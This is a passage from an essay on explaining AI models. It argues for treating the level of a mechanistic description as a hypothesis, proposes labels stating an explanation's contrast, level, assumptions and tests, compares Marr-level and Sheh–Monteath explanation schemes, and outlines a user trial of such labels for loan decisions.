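Hu and colleagues treat the choice of level as a hypothesis. Someone who looks for single units that carry a sum will tend to describe the network in terms of single units, because that is where the method produced a result. In the network with the tilted axes, such a description would have hidden the procedure. Hu and colleagues recommend testing neighbouring levels, for instance by checking whether the rest of the layer still carries the sum without a unit identified this way. In the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, researchers could still read the details of a task from the activity of many neurons together after excluding the neurons that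 individually responded to those details.

They also distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses, which mattered earlier for the feature for French. Many areas of the human visual system contain information about an object's category, but only some of them predict how a person will categorise it.

A unit can be causally relevant without playing the causal role we proposed. With (4,5,1) as the source, any answer other than 6 shows that the unit is relevant, and an answer of 12 also supports the proposed role. Experiments on zebra finches illustrate the difference. When researchers temporarily silenced a certain brain region, the birds' song broke down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region it recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions further along, so its effect was a poor guide to what the silenced region itself contributes.

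Two more principles concern how parts work together and which findings hold across conditions. Mice plan movements using a region found on both sides of the brain. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the mouse had to act. This suggests that each side can restore the other, which experiments on one side alone could not have shown. Researchers should also check which parts of their account hold in other conditions or networks, and be ready to change the level at which they describe the mechanism. All of these steps depend on how researchers measure.

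Causal abstraction is a good test of use and role, but only for the algorithm and type of map the researcher chose. To treat the level as a hypothesis, the researcher has to compare several candidates and tell readers which ones.

### Four things an explanation could state

Readers of an explanation of an AI model usually can't repeat the tests behind it. The explanation could at least come with a short label that states the question and its contrast, the level, what the explanation takes for granted, and the test it has passed. The table gives example labels for the Shapley values of a loan applicant with a steady job and a clean record, and for the adding network if it had passed every swap.

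| | Loan applicant | Adding network |
|---|---|---|
| Question and contrast | Why did she score 1, when someone with no job and a bad record would score 0? | Does it add the first two numbers first, rather than the last two? |
| Level | The inputs and output of one prediction | The procedure |
| Taken for granted | The comparison with that other person, and how the model combines the inputs | How the weights give the unit its value |
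| Test passed | None, since the scores add up for every model | The right answer in a million swaps |
| Not tested | What would happen if she lost her job | Numbers above 9 |

The label's entry for the test needs the most care. With a flexible enough map, an explanation would reach "100 per cent accuracy" even on a random network, so the label should also include the type of map and whether other explanations passed.

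In a 2021 paper, the philosopher Carlos Zednik used Marr's levels to classify explanations by what people need. Someone refused a loan by an AI system mainly needs to know what the system does and why, which belongs to Marr's top level. A developer who has to repair the system needs to know how it works and where to change it, which belongs to the two lower levels.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) instead describes explanations along three dimensions. The source of an explanation is either the process that made the decision or a later reconstruction. Depth has three levels. The shallowest explanations only name the attributes that mattered, deeper ones also show how the system used them, and the deepest also explain how training led the system to use them that way. The scope is either one decision or the system's behaviour in general.

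The two schemes overlap only partly. Marr's levels all describe the current system, whereas Sheh and Monteath's greatest depth goes back to its training, an earlier cause. The loan applicant would also learn from their scope not to draw conclusions about other people from her own scores, which she would not learn from Marr's levels. But, as they point out, their scheme counts a printout of every weight and every unit's activity as coming from the decision process, even though it would help almost nobody. Marr's levels would show what is wrong with such a printout. A label could sensibly combine Marr's level with Sheh and Monteath's scope, but it would also need to state the contrast and the test.

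Some of Sheh and Monteath's advice is doubtful. They hold that only one explanation matches a system's decision process, which is hard to reconcile with Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits, or with the view of Williams and colleagues that a network has no single correct division into parts. They also suggest that an ordinary user of a service robot may be better off with a plausible explanation than a true one, if it fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. Users would need to know that the explanation was only plausible, or they could easily believe that they understood the robot's mechanism. The terms are also easy to confuse, and Sheh and Monteath themselves swap depth and scope in a passage about legal compliance. Plain sentences would probably work better than these terms for loan applicants.

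### A trial of such labels

Labels may not help, because people may skip them or take a detail such as "a million swaps" as another sign that nothing is missing. A trial could test this by showing four groups the same Shapley values for the same loan decisions. One group would see only these values. A second would also read in a label what the values compare, and that they don't show how the model combines its inputs or what would happen if an applicant's situation changed. A third would instead read a general warning that the explanation may be incomplete. The fourth would read an equally long text about the model's internal parts, because a reminder of parts can lower people's ratings without telling them anything about limits.

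Everyone would then rate how well they could answer three questions: which facts counted for this applicant, what would happen if she lost her job, and what the model would decide about someone else. They would answer the questions only after giving these ratings, since people also lower their ratings once they see how badly they have predicted a model. If the label works, ratings should fall for the second and third questions but stay the same for the first, which the scores answer. The general warning would probably lower all three, so readers would also doubt what they had correctly understood.

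The trial would need about 200 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, the size Zemla and Corral found with reminders of mechanism. At the end, every participant could run the model on a few applicants they choose. People who have understood the label should use these runs to find out what happens when an applicant loses her job.
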